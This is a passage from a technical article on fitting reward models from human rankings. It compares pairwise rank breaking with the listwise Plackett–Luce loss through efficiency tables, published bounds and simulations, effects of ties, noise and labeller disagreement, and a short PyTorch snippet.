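Weighting each pair by 1/m, where m is the number of responses left at its stage, corrects this imbalance. Every push in the fourth column is then half the listwise push, and the same is true for the losers. So when all the rewards are equal, the two gradients are proportional for any ranking.

Khetan and Oh arrived at a slightly different weight by studying an upper bound on the error. For comparisons between the response at position p and those below it, they use

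1 / (K − p)

When a response takes position p, m = K − p + 1 responses remain, so this weight is 1/(m − 1). It gives every stage the same total weight, regardless of how many pairs the stage contains. Compared with the listwise loss, it slightly favors the late choices. When all scores are equal, its gradient is 0.56 times the listwise gradient with nine responses left and equal to it with two left. Both weights treat all comparisons from one position equally, so the estimator stays consistent.

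Once the rewards differ, no weight that depends only on position reproduces the listwise gradient. In the running example, a, b and c have strengths 2, 1 and 1, and the labeller ranks a ≻ b ≻ c. At the true rewards, the pushes are:

| Response | Listwise loss | Full breaking | Weight 1/m, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| c | −0.75 | −0.83 | −0.72 |

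The doubling only changes the scale, so that the last column can be compared with the first. The stage weights bring the pushes close to the listwise ones but don't match them exactly.

### How much efficiency full breaking loses

The efficiency of an estimator is the large-sample variance of maximum likelihood divided by the estimator's variance. An efficiency of 0.8 means the estimator needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many rankings as maximum likelihood to reach the same precision.

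At equal rewards, the push on a response depends only on its place in the ranking, which makes the calculation short. With full breaking, the push is wins minus expected wins, so it falls by 1 from each place to the next. With the listwise loss, the response in place p gets

1 − (1/K + 1/(K−1) + … + 1/(K−p+1))

For nine responses, this gives:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
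| Full breaking | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Listwise loss | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.33 | −0.83 | −1.83 |

Full breaking treats first and last place as equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Under the Plackett–Luce model, last place is about twice as informative as first, because a response has to lose all eight choices to finish there.

The efficiency of full breaking is the squared correlation between these two rows. By the sandwich formula, the full-breaking estimate has a variance equal to the variance of its pushes divided by the square of the loss's curvature. The maximum likelihood estimate has a variance of 1 over the variance of the listwise pushes. The curvature equals the covariance between the two kinds of push, which follows from differentiating the identity that the full-breaking pushes average to zero at the true rewards. Efficiency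 is the maximum likelihood variance divided by the full-breaking variance, so it equals the squared covariance over the product of the variances of the two kinds of push.

Write H_K for the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Summed over the K places, the squares of the full-breaking pushes come to K(K² − 1)/12, the squares of the listwise pushes to K − H_K, and the products of the two to K(K − 1)/4. The efficiency of full breaking at equal rewards is then

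3K(K − 1) / [4(K + 1)(K − H_K)]

The squares of the rows for nine responses sum to 60 and 6.171 and their products sum to 18, which gives 18² / (60 × 6.171) = 0.875, the same value as the formula. The term K − H_K also agrees with the information that Hajek and colleagues derive for a Plackett–Luce ranking with equal rewards, in their lower bound on the error of unbiased estimators.

The same method gives the efficiency of other choices. The second column below expresses the information in a ranking as a number of independent pairs.

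| Responses ranked | Independent pairs a ranking is worth, listwise | Efficiency of full breaking | Efficiency with weight 1/(m−1) | Efficiency of random disjoint pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.939 | 0.972 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 0.905 | 0.967 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 12.3 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 0.32 |
| Very many | 2K | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

Full breaking requires about 14% more rankings than the listwise loss when each ranking has nine responses, and 6.5% more when each has four. When the rewards are equal, it never requires more than a third extra, even for very long rankings. Keeping only disjoint pairs requires far more rankings than full breaking does.

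A simulation by Hajek and colleagues supports the figure of 0.25 for disjoint pairs. They generated complete rankings of 1,024 items, cut each one at random into rankings of k items (disjoint pairs when k = 2), and fitted the pieces by maximum likelihood. Using pairs instead of complete rankings raised the mean squared error roughly fourfold when all the items had the same reward and sixfold when their rewards were spread between −2 and 2.

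Full breaking loses efficiency only because it adds up the stages in the wrong proportions. If the labeller names just the best response, there is only one stage, so comparing the winner with every loser is fully efficient when the rewards are equal.

### When the rewards differ

Unequal rewards can make the loss larger or smaller. The next table shows how efficiently three weightings estimate the difference in reward between a and b as the strength of a varies, with b and c fixed at a strength of 1. The values come from applying the sandwich formula to the six possible rankings.

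| Strength of a | Full breaking | Weight 1/m | Weight 1/(m−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.912 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.969 |

Full breaking does worst when a is weak, because a weak response is usually still unranked at the last choice, and full breaking gives that choice too little weight. A strong response is usually picked at the first choice, which full breaking already weights heavily, so reweighting gains almost nothing. For three responses, the weight 1/m is never far from the best in these cases.

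Since the best weights depend on the rewards, an analyst can estimate the rewards first and then choose the weights. Zhao and Xia tried this on simulated rankings of ten items whose true rewards were spread between 0 and 5. They estimated the rewards with Khetan and Oh's estimator, multiplied each pair's weight by 1/(|r_i − r_j| + 4) using those estimates, and fitted the model again. This factor gives relatively more weight to pairs of items with similar estimated rewards. It doesn't depend on which item won, so it introduces no bias in large samples.

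Over 50,000 trials, the second fit reduced the average error when there were many rankings, but it took longer to run. Two iterations of an algorithm by Maystre and Grossglauser, which approaches the maximum likelihood estimate, were slower still but more accurate than either fit. Zhao and Xia chose their weights by intuition and know of no efficient way to compute the best ones. For complete rankings, the listwise gradient already contains suitable weights, (w_i + w_j)/W, which are recomputed at every step.

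### Khetan and Oh's bound and simulations

Khetan and Oh wanted a guarantee for finite amounts of data, including partial rankings. In their setting, each person ranks a subset of d items and reveals some separators, the responses whose comparisons with everything below them are safe to use. Let N be the total number of separators over all people. With the weight 1/(K − p) and a large enough N, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3e³/d³,

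(root mean squared error per item) ≤ C × √(d log d / N)

where

C = 4√2 × e^(4b) × (1 + e^(2b))² / (αγ)

The true rewards lie between −b and b. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the ranked subsets connect the whole collection. The number γ is at most 1 and shrinks when separators are near the bottom of the ranking, because strong items then rarely appear in the comparisons.

If α and γ stay away from zero, the number of separators needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of items. The bound is useful for this growth rate but not for estimating the size of the error in practice. With b = 2, C exceeds 50 million even before the division by αγ. In addition, γ is tiny for complete rankings, because the last separator is always next to the bottom.

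For ordered lists of people's top choices, including complete rankings, Khetan and Oh therefore prove a second bound that doesn't involve γ. The proof weights every pair by 1/K instead of 1/(K − p). If all the rankings have the same length, these weights are uniform, so the theorem guarantees the same rate for plain full breaking. The argument for unequal stage weights depends on the simulations.

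The main simulation had 1,024 items with rewards drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, and 128,000 people, each of whom ranked the top few of 128 randomly chosen items. Breaking with the weight 1/(K − p) had the same error as maximum likelihood, and both had lower error than breaking with uniform weights. The equal-reward calculation would suggest this for long rankings. For a complete ranking of 128 items, it gives an efficiency of 0.994 with Khetan and Oh's weights and 0.77 with uniform ones. But if people rank only their top 16, the number of items left barely changes from stage to stage, so uniform weights would lose almost nothing at equal rewards.

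To make the weights matter more, Khetan and Oh then placed one separator at the top of the ranking of 128 items and the rest at the very bottom. With three separators, the stages contain 127, 2 and 1 pairs, so the last two stages have little influence under uniform weights. At equal rewards, uniform weights would have an efficiency of 0.48 relative to the best stage weights, compared with 0.92 for the weight 1/(K − p). The simulation, which used unequal rewards, also showed a constant-factor improvement.

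Hajek and colleagues also used uniform weights within each ranking when they proved that full breaking comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible error. They compared it with an oracle that has access to the labellers' hidden impressions of the items, not just the order of those impressions. Even the oracle's squared error, summed over the items, is at least on the order of the number of items squared, divided by the combined length of all the rankings.

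The two results are compatible because a bound of this kind ignores constant factors, so estimators with efficiencies of 0.75 and 1 both count as nearly optimal. Khetan and Oh likewise attribute the remaining gap to the uniform weights, not to a weakness in the earlier proof.

Efficiency assumes that the Plackett–Luce model is right, so the better weights may not help on real rankings. Khetan and Oh fitted several methods to the 5,000 complete sushi rankings described earlier and measured how well each method's order agreed with the individual rankings. Their weighted breaking and maximum likelihood both had an average Kendall correlation of 0.309, while the Borda count, which orders items by average rank, had 0.315. On complete rankings, full breaking with uniform weights always produces the Borda order, since it gives a higher reward to the item with more wins. The difference is tiny, and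 Kendall correlation is higher for an order that agrees with more pairwise verdicts, which is close to what the Borda count is designed to do.

### The analysis of InstructGPT's split

The results so far are for estimating a separate reward for each item from many rankings of the same items. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the split used for InstructGPT in a setting closer to reward modelling, where each ranking can have a new prompt and new responses.

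They assume that the reward is linear:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of d numbers, called features, and θ contains the d weights to learn. In a language model, φ would be the network's internal state just before the layer that outputs the reward. Zhu and colleagues take φ as known and fixed, so training changes only the last layer, though they point out that InstructGPT's training could also change φ. They also assume that labellers rank K responses according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the true reward is a linear function of the features.

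Under these assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that the split and listwise estimators both converge to the true θ. The split estimator's error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings. They measure error only along differences between features that occur in the data, since the rankings contain no information about other differences. Their bound for the listwise estimator is larger by a factor of K², but they think this probably reflects a loose proof rather than an advantage of splitting.

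The large-sample variances, by contrast, favor the listwise estimator. It is maximum likelihood under the assumed model, so its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, the lowest that a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. The split estimator has a sandwich variance, which can't be lower than that. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the listwise loss is more efficient than the one used for InstructGPT. They give formulas for both variances but don't calculate how much they differ.

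If θ = 0, every response has the same true reward, so the equal-reward formula applies. The linear features enter both variances in the same way, so the efficiency of the split is again 0.939 for K = 4 and 0.875 for K = 9, whatever the features are.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the estimators in a simulation with three features. They drew the features and the true θ from normal distributions, so the rewards were unequal, and used between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both estimators' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The listwise error was smaller, by a wider margin for nine responses than for four, in line with the efficiencies above. The simulation confirms the theory, but its model was correctly specified and had only three features, so it doesn't show that the gap would persist in practice for a network with billions of parameters.

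More precise rewards don't guarantee better behaviour from the language model trained on them. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of expected reward, however many comparisons there are. The fitted reward of a rarely compared response is sometimes much too high. A pessimistic rule, which lowers the estimated value of choices the data cover poorly, avoids this failure with either the split or the listwise estimator.

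### What the listwise loss costs

For complete rankings, the listwise loss takes almost no more computation than the pairwise loss, since both use the same K rewards. Khetan and Oh likewise point out that when people rank their top choices in order, maximum likelihood is already fast, so breaking saves no time.

In PyTorch, with the rewards of one prompt's K responses in order from best to worst, the listwise loss takes two lines. Weighting the pairs by 1/m takes a small change to the pairwise code:

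```python
# Listwise loss: log of the total strength still unranked, minus the reward chosen
remaining = torch.logcumsumexp(scores.flip(0), dim=0).flip(0)
listwise = (remaining - scores).sum()

# Full breaking with stage weights 1/m
i, j = torch.triu_indices(K, K, offset=1)      # i starts at 0, so m = K - i
weighted = (-F.logsigmoid(scores[i] - scores[j]) / (K - i)).sum()
```

A developer who already has code for pairs can therefore recover most of the lost efficiency by adding weights. The code still needs the ranking each pair came from and the number of responses left at that stage, but a file with one chosen and one rejected response per row doesn't record either.

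### The price of breaking partial rankings

With partial rankings, breaking can save a great deal of computation, but it also loses more information. Khetan and Oh measured the loss when each person reveals only the item in position p and the unordered groups above and below it. Maximum likelihood then needs a sum of (p − 1)! terms per person, while consistent breaking uses only the K − p comparisons between that item and those below it. In the earlier example with 20 items and p = 11, that is 9 of the 109 implied comparisons.

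Breaking raises the mean squared error by about a factor of p, ignoring logarithms. Khetan and Oh obtained this figure by comparing an upper bound on the error of breaking with a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimator, so the true increase could be smaller. An increase of this size is plausible because breaking discards information about which p − 1 items ranked above the named one.

An analyst can recover some of this information by comparing groups. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, call the method generalised rank breaking. It splits a partial ranking into ordered groups and finds the probability that each group ranks above everything below it. In the partial ranking a ≻ {b, c, d} ≻ e ≻ f, the groups give three comparisons:

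- a above the other five
- {b, c, d} above {e, f}
- e above f

Pairwise breaking has to discard the second comparison, because the six pairs inside it would bias the rewards. The comparison can be used as a single event without biasing the rewards. The Plackett–Luce probability of that event is a sum over the 3! = 6 orders in which b, c and d could take the next three places.

When a labeller names only the worst response, the answer contains no separator, but the same approach can still use it. In the running example, if c is the worst, the event is {a, b} ≻ c. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ a ≻ c, which is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

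The analyst sets a limit M on the size of the upper group and ignores comparisons that exceed it. With M = 1, only separators remain and the method amounts to consistent pairwise breaking. Raising M uses more of the data, but the number of terms in the largest sum grows as M!. Khetan and Oh prove that the total loss is still convex and the estimator is consistent, as long as at least one comparison falls within the limit. In an example where people reveal a top item, then an unordered pair, then an unordered group of three and so on, the upper bound on the root mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M.

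In a test of this with 256 items, each person saw 32 and revealed groups of one to five. A larger M gave a lower error, and for every M the error fell in proportion to 1/n. As before, extracting all the implied pairs gave an error that did not vanish as n grew.

Knowing the order inside a group added surprisingly little in some cases. Khetan and Oh took real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, drawn from a menu of 100, and hid the order within each person's top m and within the rest. For m up to 6, their estimator did as well as one that used the order of the top m.

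This is encouraging for developers who ask labellers only to mark the good responses. With three good responses out of nine, the sum has six terms per prompt, which take negligible compute compared with running the network.

### Weights across prompts

Labellers may rank four responses to one prompt and nine to another, so a developer also has to decide how much each prompt counts. Any positive weight keeps full breaking consistent if the developer fixes it before seeing the ranking. Each prompt's expected gradient is zero at the true rewards, and a fixed weight doesn't change that. The weight can depend on the number of responses, the topic or the labeller.

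A weight that depends on the verdicts, such as one divided by the number of pairs without ties, has no such guarantee.

This freedom assumes that some setting of the network gives the true rewards for every prompt. If none does, the weights also determine which prompts the network fits best.

The most precise of the safe weights accounts for the dependence between pairs. At equal rewards, the variance of a prompt's summed gradient is (K + 1)/3 times what it would be if the pairs were independent. Weighting each prompt's sum in inverse proportion to this factor, by 1/(K + 1), minimises the variance of the fitted parameters. A prompt with nine responses then has a total weight of 36/10 and a prompt with four has 6/5, so the longer ranking counts three times as much.

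The next table compares this with other choices. The last column gives the efficiency relative to the best weight for full breaking, assuming that every K from four to nine is equally common and that the responses to each prompt are equally good.

| Weight on the sum of a prompt's pair losses | Nine-response prompt relative to a four-response prompt | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum over all pairs) | 6 | 0.96 |
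| 2/(K(K−1)) (average within each prompt) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1/(K−1) | 2.25 | 0.99 |
| 1/(K+1) | 3 | 1 |

Summing the pairwise losses within each ranking gives long rankings too much weight, and averaging them gives too little. Averaging, which InstructGPT's loss appears to do, is the less efficient of the two here. In their analysis, Hajek and colleagues weighted each pair by 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of items ranked, to adjust for subsets of different sizes. This weighting is very close to the best. The listwise loss can be summed over prompts without extra weights, because the likelihood already gives each ranking the right weight under the model.

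The choice of weights matters much more when the set sizes vary more. In a simulation by Khetan and Oh, 1,024 people each ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and 81,920 others each named the best item in a smaller set. With the weight 1/(K − p), the size of the smaller sets hardly affected the error. With uniform weights and sets of two, the mean squared error was roughly ten times as high, because the few long rankings outweighed the many short ones.

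The relative efficiencies in the table account only for labeller noise, not for what a network learns from seeing more prompts. If differences between prompts limit the reward model more than labeller noise does, the prompts are closer to equally informative, and averaging within each prompt works better. The weights 1/(K − 1) and 1/(K + 1) are a reasonable compromise when the developer doesn't know which source of error is larger.

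## Rankings that break the model's assumptions

The case for full breaking so far depends on the Plackett–Luce model, but real labellers may not follow it. They may lose interest before they reach the bottom of the list, declare ties, or disagree about what makes a response good. If they don't follow the model, the fitted rewards depend on which features of the rankings the fitting method is designed to match.

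For comparisons of any origin, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising

Σ_(i<j) q_ij × KL(p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j))

Here p_ij is the actual probability that i wins a comparison with j, q_ij is the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Full breaking of complete rankings gives every pair the same share, so the pairwise loss finds the rewards whose pair probabilities are closest to the actual ones. The listwise loss instead finds the Plackett–Luce model closest to the actual distribution of whole rankings. If the actual rankings don't follow a Plackett–Luce model, the two losses generally lead to different rewards.

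The table shows three methods' estimates of a's strength relative to b in the running example, with unlimited data. Winner-only pairs compare the first-placed response with each of the others. The underlying strengths are 2, 1 and 1 in every row except the last, where a's reward averages log 2 across labellers. A perfect method would therefore give 2 in every row.

| How labellers produce the ranking | Winner-only pairs | Full breaking | Listwise loss |
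|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choose the best properly, order the rest at random | 2 | 1.67 | 1.59 |
| Remove the worst first, then the next worst | 2.29 | 2 | 1.94 |
| Compare all pairs separately, and start again if the results are circular | 2.67 | 2.5 | 2.47 |
| Half give a a strength of 4, half a strength of 1 | 2 | 1.86 | 1.82 |

### Careless lower ranks

In the second row, the labeller picks the best response with the Plackett–Luce probabilities and then orders the other two at random. Response a comes first with probability 1/2. Response c comes first with probability 1/4, and a then ranks above b half the time. The probability that a ranks above b is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and full breaking gives a ratio of 5/3. Winner-only pairs leave out the random part of the ranking and still give a ratio of 2.

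The listwise loss does worse than full breaking because it gives late choices more influence, and here the last choice is pure noise. Stage weights of 1/m improve efficiency when the model is right, but they also give late choices more influence, which lowers the ratio to 11/7, or about 1.57. With nine responses, where a has strength 2 and the others have strength 1, full breaking gives a ratio of 1.22 and the listwise loss gives 1.15.

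Winner-only pairs avoid this bias but give estimates with more variance. According to the large-sample formulas, full breaking estimates the difference in reward between a and b more accurately when there are fewer than about 60 rankings of the three responses. Beyond that, its bias outweighs its lower variance. A developer who trusts the first few places can use a top-k breaking, which remains consistent if labellers make the first k choices properly, whatever they do afterwards.

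Economists have long suspected that lower ranks are less reliable. Their version of the Plackett–Luce model, the rank-ordered logit, makes the reward a weighted sum of an item's features. Marketing researchers developed the same model independently and called it the exploded logit (*Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*). If the model holds, adding lower ranks to the data should make the estimated weights more precise without shifting them systematically. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, review studies, starting with Chapman and Staelin in 1982, in which the estimates shifted systematically. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimates often shrank steadily towards zero with each lower rank.

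The usual explanation is that ranking many items is tiring and that people know their favourites better than the order of the rest. Several economists therefore fitted models in which lower choices can be less reliable. In Yan and Yoo's general form, each stage of the ranking has its own set of weights, and careless ordering corresponds to weights near zero at the late stages.

Shrinkage does not prove that labellers were careless, however. Winner-only pairs give the largest ratio and the listwise loss the smallest in every misspecified row of the table, but only one of those rows involves careless labellers. Yan and Yoo also point out that a small departure from Gumbel noise produces this pattern even when everyone ranks with equal care from top to bottom.

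A developer can narrow down the cause by also asking labellers to judge some pairs, chosen in advance, separately. If labellers sort their impressions of the responses, and the noise in each impression is independent, a has the same chance of beating b whether they judge the pair alone or rank nine responses, whatever the noise distribution. Careless ordering makes the two rates differ. In the example, a beats b in 5/8 of the rankings but in 2/3 of the separate judgements.

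### Noise that is not Gumbel

Suppose that the labeller's impressions have normal noise with a variance of 1. The probability that i beats j is then

Φ((r_i − r_j)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probit curve resembles the logistic curve but approaches 0 and 1 faster, so the Bradley–Terry model cannot match all the pair probabilities exactly.

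Yan and Yoo consider three items whose rewards are 1.11 apart, with normal noise that has the same variance as the standard Gumbel distribution. They calculate what winner-only data and the listwise loss give with unlimited rankings. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pair probabilities adds the row for full breaking.

| | Gap between first and second item | Gap between second and third item |
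|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Winner-only pairs | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Full breaking | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Listwise loss | 1.02 | 0.95 |

Full breaking shrinks both gaps by 8% but keeps them equal, because it treats the top and bottom of a ranking alike and normal noise is symmetric. Winner-only pairs are the safest choice when lower ranks are filled in carelessly, but they distort the spacing most. They reproduce each item's chance of coming first, whereas the listwise loss gives the best item a 66.7% chance when the true figure is 68.6%.

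The shrinkage disappears if the developer replaces −log σ(r_i − r_j) with −log Φ((r_i − r_j)/√2), because full breaking then uses the right probability for each pair. Zhao and Xia prove that, for normal noise, this composite likelihood is consistent only with full breaking. The top-k breakings and stage weights that are safe under Plackett–Luce all introduce bias here, even with Φ in the loss. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved a similar result for their balance equations in 2014, showing that only full breaking is consistent when the noise is symmetric and has unlimited range.

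Winner-only breaking is inconsistent under symmetric noise. With such noise, reversing every ranking has the same effect as reversing the sign of every reward, so if a breaking is consistent, its mirror image must be too. For three positions, winner-only breaking compares first with second and first with third, and its mirror image compares third with second and third with first. Together they contain the three comparisons of full breaking, plus a second comparison of first with third. If winner-only breaking were consistent, this combination would be too, and because full breaking is consistent, removing its three comparisons would leave a consistent breaking. But only the comparison of first with third would remain, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that this breaking is inconsistent for every noise distribution with unlimited range.

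The safe breakings change again if the Gumbel distribution is reversed, so that its long tail is on the side of bad impressions. The labeller then in effect builds the ranking from the bottom up, removing the worst response first with probability proportional to exp(−r). Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that the rule on positions also reverses, so an analyst who compares a position with any higher position must compare it with all higher positions. Comparing every response with the last one becomes safe, while winner-only pairs overstate the differences, as the third row of the first table shows. Full breaking works in both directions because both give the same Bradley–Terry pair probabilities.

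Pairs also simplify computation when the noise is normal, because the probability of a whole ranking has no closed form. In simulations with ten items, Zhao and Xia found that full breaking with the probit curve was faster and more accurate than the 2014 balance equations.

A developer who needs only the order of the responses can recover it without knowing the noise distribution. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) assumes only that the noise is independent, has the same distribution for every item, and is log-concave, a property that the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions share. Under these assumptions, item i beats item j more than half the time if and only if i has the higher reward. The paper's algorithm breaks each ranking into all its pairs, computes the win rates, and collects more rankings until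 every rate is precise enough.

The algorithm aims to correctly order, with high probability, every pair of items whose rewards differ by at least ε. For small ε, the number of rankings it needs grows at most like V/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where V is an upper bound on the variance of the noise. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that this rate is close to the best possible. If labellers name only the winner, the number also depends on how often the least likely winner comes first, because there is little evidence about the place of an item that rarely wins.

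The ordinary logistic loss with full breaking also recovers the right order under such noise. A better response is more likely to beat each opponent, so it has more expected wins and gets a higher reward.

### Rankings built from separate comparisons

Under the Mallows–Bradley–Terry model, the labeller compares every pair independently, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and reports the result if it forms a ranking. If the result is circular, the labeller starts again. Sawadogo, Lafon and Dossou-Gbété (2019), in *Combining MM-Algorithms and MCMC Procedures for Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Mallows-Bradley-Terry Models*, give the probability of a ranking in a form equivalent to

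P(ranking) = (1/Z) × Π_i w_i^(wins of i)

where Z is the sum of the product over all K! rankings. Starting again has the same effect as deleting the circular results and rescaling the rest. In the running example, as noted earlier, this raises the probability that a ranks above b from 2/3 to 5/7, so full breaking gives a ratio of 5/2 instead of 2.

This bias arises because the full-breaking loss leaves out the restarts. The loss correctly treats the labeller's comparisons as independent and multiplies their probabilities, but the probability of a reported ranking is that product divided by the probability that the comparisons contain no cycle. This divisor depends on the rewards. It is 3/4 when all three responses are equally good and 7/9 when a has strength 2 and the other two have strength 1. In the second case, a wins two thirds of its comparisons overall but only half of those in discarded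 cycles, so restarting removes a larger share of its losses than of its wins.

The bias grows with the length of the ranking. If response a has a strength of 2 and eight other responses each have a strength of 1, full breaking estimates a's strength at about 7.1.

A correct fit requires computing Z, a sum with 24 terms for four responses and 362,880 for nine. Sawadogo and colleagues avoid computing the sum by simulating rankings with a Markov chain that repeatedly swaps two items. In simulations with four and eight items, their average estimates were close to the true values. Their likelihood uses only each item's number of wins, the same information that full breaking uses, so the two methods rank the items in the same order but estimate different distances between them.

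Few labellers would compare 36 pairs repeatedly until the results formed a consistent ranking. But a developer can create the same bias by collecting separate judgements of every pair and discarding prompts with circular results as unreliable. Keeping the circular results avoids the bias, because the judgements then follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Ties

InstructGPT's developers dropped tied pairs, and whether this distorts the rewards depends on why labellers declare ties. Davidson's model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, gives the three possible outcomes for responses i and j probabilities in the proportions

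i wins : j wins : tie = w_i : w_j : ν√(w_i w_j)

where ν sets how common ties are. Dropping the ties leaves wins in the ratio w_i to w_j, so the Bradley–Terry loss still recovers the right rewards.

Rao and Kupper's model assumes instead that the labeller declares a tie when the two impressions are too close to tell apart. Response i wins only if its impression is higher by more than a threshold log θ, which gives

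P(i wins) = w_i / (w_i + θw_j)

For a and b with θ = 2, a wins with probability 1/2, b wins with probability 1/5, and they tie with probability 3/10. Dropping the ties gives a ratio of 5/2. Narrow wins make up 40% of b's wins but 25% of a's, so b loses a larger share of its wins when narrow wins become ties. As θ increases, the ratio approaches 4, the square of the true ratio.

Counting a tie as half a win for each response still biases the rewards. If the true strength ratio between two responses is 2, the estimate is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, under Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2, and 1.61 under Davidson's model with the same share of ties. To get unbiased rewards, a developer has to include the tie probability in the loss, which adds one parameter, and choose between the two models.

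These formulas describe one pair at a time, but a ranking with ties contains whole groups. One extension of Davidson's model lets the labeller put two responses in the same place, with probability proportional to the square root of the product of their strengths. If two equally good responses would tie one third of the time and three-way ties never occur, dropping the tied pairs in the running example gives a ratio of 1.74. When a shares first place with c, the odds in its favour over b are only √2, because the probability of a tie depends on the square root of a's strength.

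### Labellers who disagree

A single reward fitted to the comparisons of many labellers reflects their average win probabilities, so it can differ from their average reward. In the last row of the first table, item a has a strength of 4 for half of the labellers and 1 for the other half, so its average reward is log 2, equivalent to a strength of 2. It beats b in 80% of the first group's rankings and 50% of the second group's. The pooled rate is 65%, which corresponds to a strength of only 1.86. The logistic curve flattens as the difference in reward grows, so a strong preference moves the pooled rate less than its size on the reward scale would suggest.

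The pooled rate can also differ from a majority vote. If 60% of labellers prefer *b* and choose it 60% of the time, while the other 40% prefer *a* and choose it 95% of the time, then *a* wins 62% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores *a* above *b*, although most labellers prefer *b*.

With three or more responses, the pooled probabilities may not fit any Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that a is a joke that just over half of readers love and the rest hate, b is a plain good answer, and c is slightly worse than b:

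| Comparison | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|
| a against b | 0.51 |
| a against c | 0.51 |
| b against c | 0.99 |

Response a would win a majority vote against either of the others. But it has only 1.02 expected wins per ranking, compared with 1.48 for b, so full breaking puts b first.

When no rewards fit exactly, the fitted model also depends on which comparisons the developer collects, through the weights q_ij in the result of Pukdee and colleagues. If a were compared with b more than 24 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted model would rank a first, even though the labellers' preferences would be the same in both datasets.

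Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, propose a method that estimates an order instead of rewards. It breaks each rater's ranking into all its pairs and chooses the overall order that agrees with the most comparisons. In the joke example, it would put *a* first. They prove that the share of wrongly ordered pairs goes to zero as the number of raters grows, provided that there are enough comparisons and all raters lean toward the same item in each pair, though they may differ in how strongly.

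This assumption allows for far more variation than Plackett–Luce but rules out real disagreement, such as some labellers preferring long responses and others short ones. Finding the best order exactly is also computationally hard for large collections, although a developer could check all 362,880 orders of nine responses. Reinforcement learning also needs scores for new responses, which an order of one prompt's existing responses does not provide by itself.

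### Pairs that go missing depending on rank

Sometimes the process that records the data removes comparisons before the analyst sees them. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, study what they call rank-dependent coarsening, where the chance of losing a response depends only on its position in the ranking. A website that records only its users' top two choices is an extreme example.

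They illustrate it with three items that have strengths of 14, 5 and 1:

| Comparison | True probability that the first wins | Probability when only the top two are recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 14 against strength 5 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Strength 14 against strength 1 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Strength 5 against strength 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The weakest item appears only when it has done unusually well, so it looks much better than it is. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues describe the recorded probabilities as no longer coherent with a Plackett–Luce model, but strengths of 3.17, 1.27 and 1 reproduce all three probabilities exactly. In general, comparisons of the top two follow a Bradley–Terry model in which item i has strength 1/(W − w_i), where w_i is its true strength and W is the sum of all the true strengths. Testing how well a Bradley–Terry model fits these pairs would therefore not reveal the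 bias.

Errors are smaller when less of the ranking is missing. If labellers in the running example skip the last-placed response half the time, full breaking of what remains gives a ratio of 11/6, or about 1.83. If the first-placed response is missing half the time instead, the ratio stays at 2, consistent with the rule on positions. There is also no bias if every pair of positions is equally likely to remain in the data.

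If items go missing from rankings only because of their rank, the better of two items still wins most of their recorded comparisons under Plackett–Luce, whichever positions the data retain. Swapping the two in a ranking that places the better one higher always gives a less probable ranking, because the better item stays in the contest longer and makes each choice in between less probable. The result is no longer guaranteed when what goes missing depends on the item itself. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give the example of a process that removes one particular item from every ranking except those where it comes last, so that it loses every recorded comparison, however good it is.

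## Experiments comparing broken pairs with whole-ranking losses

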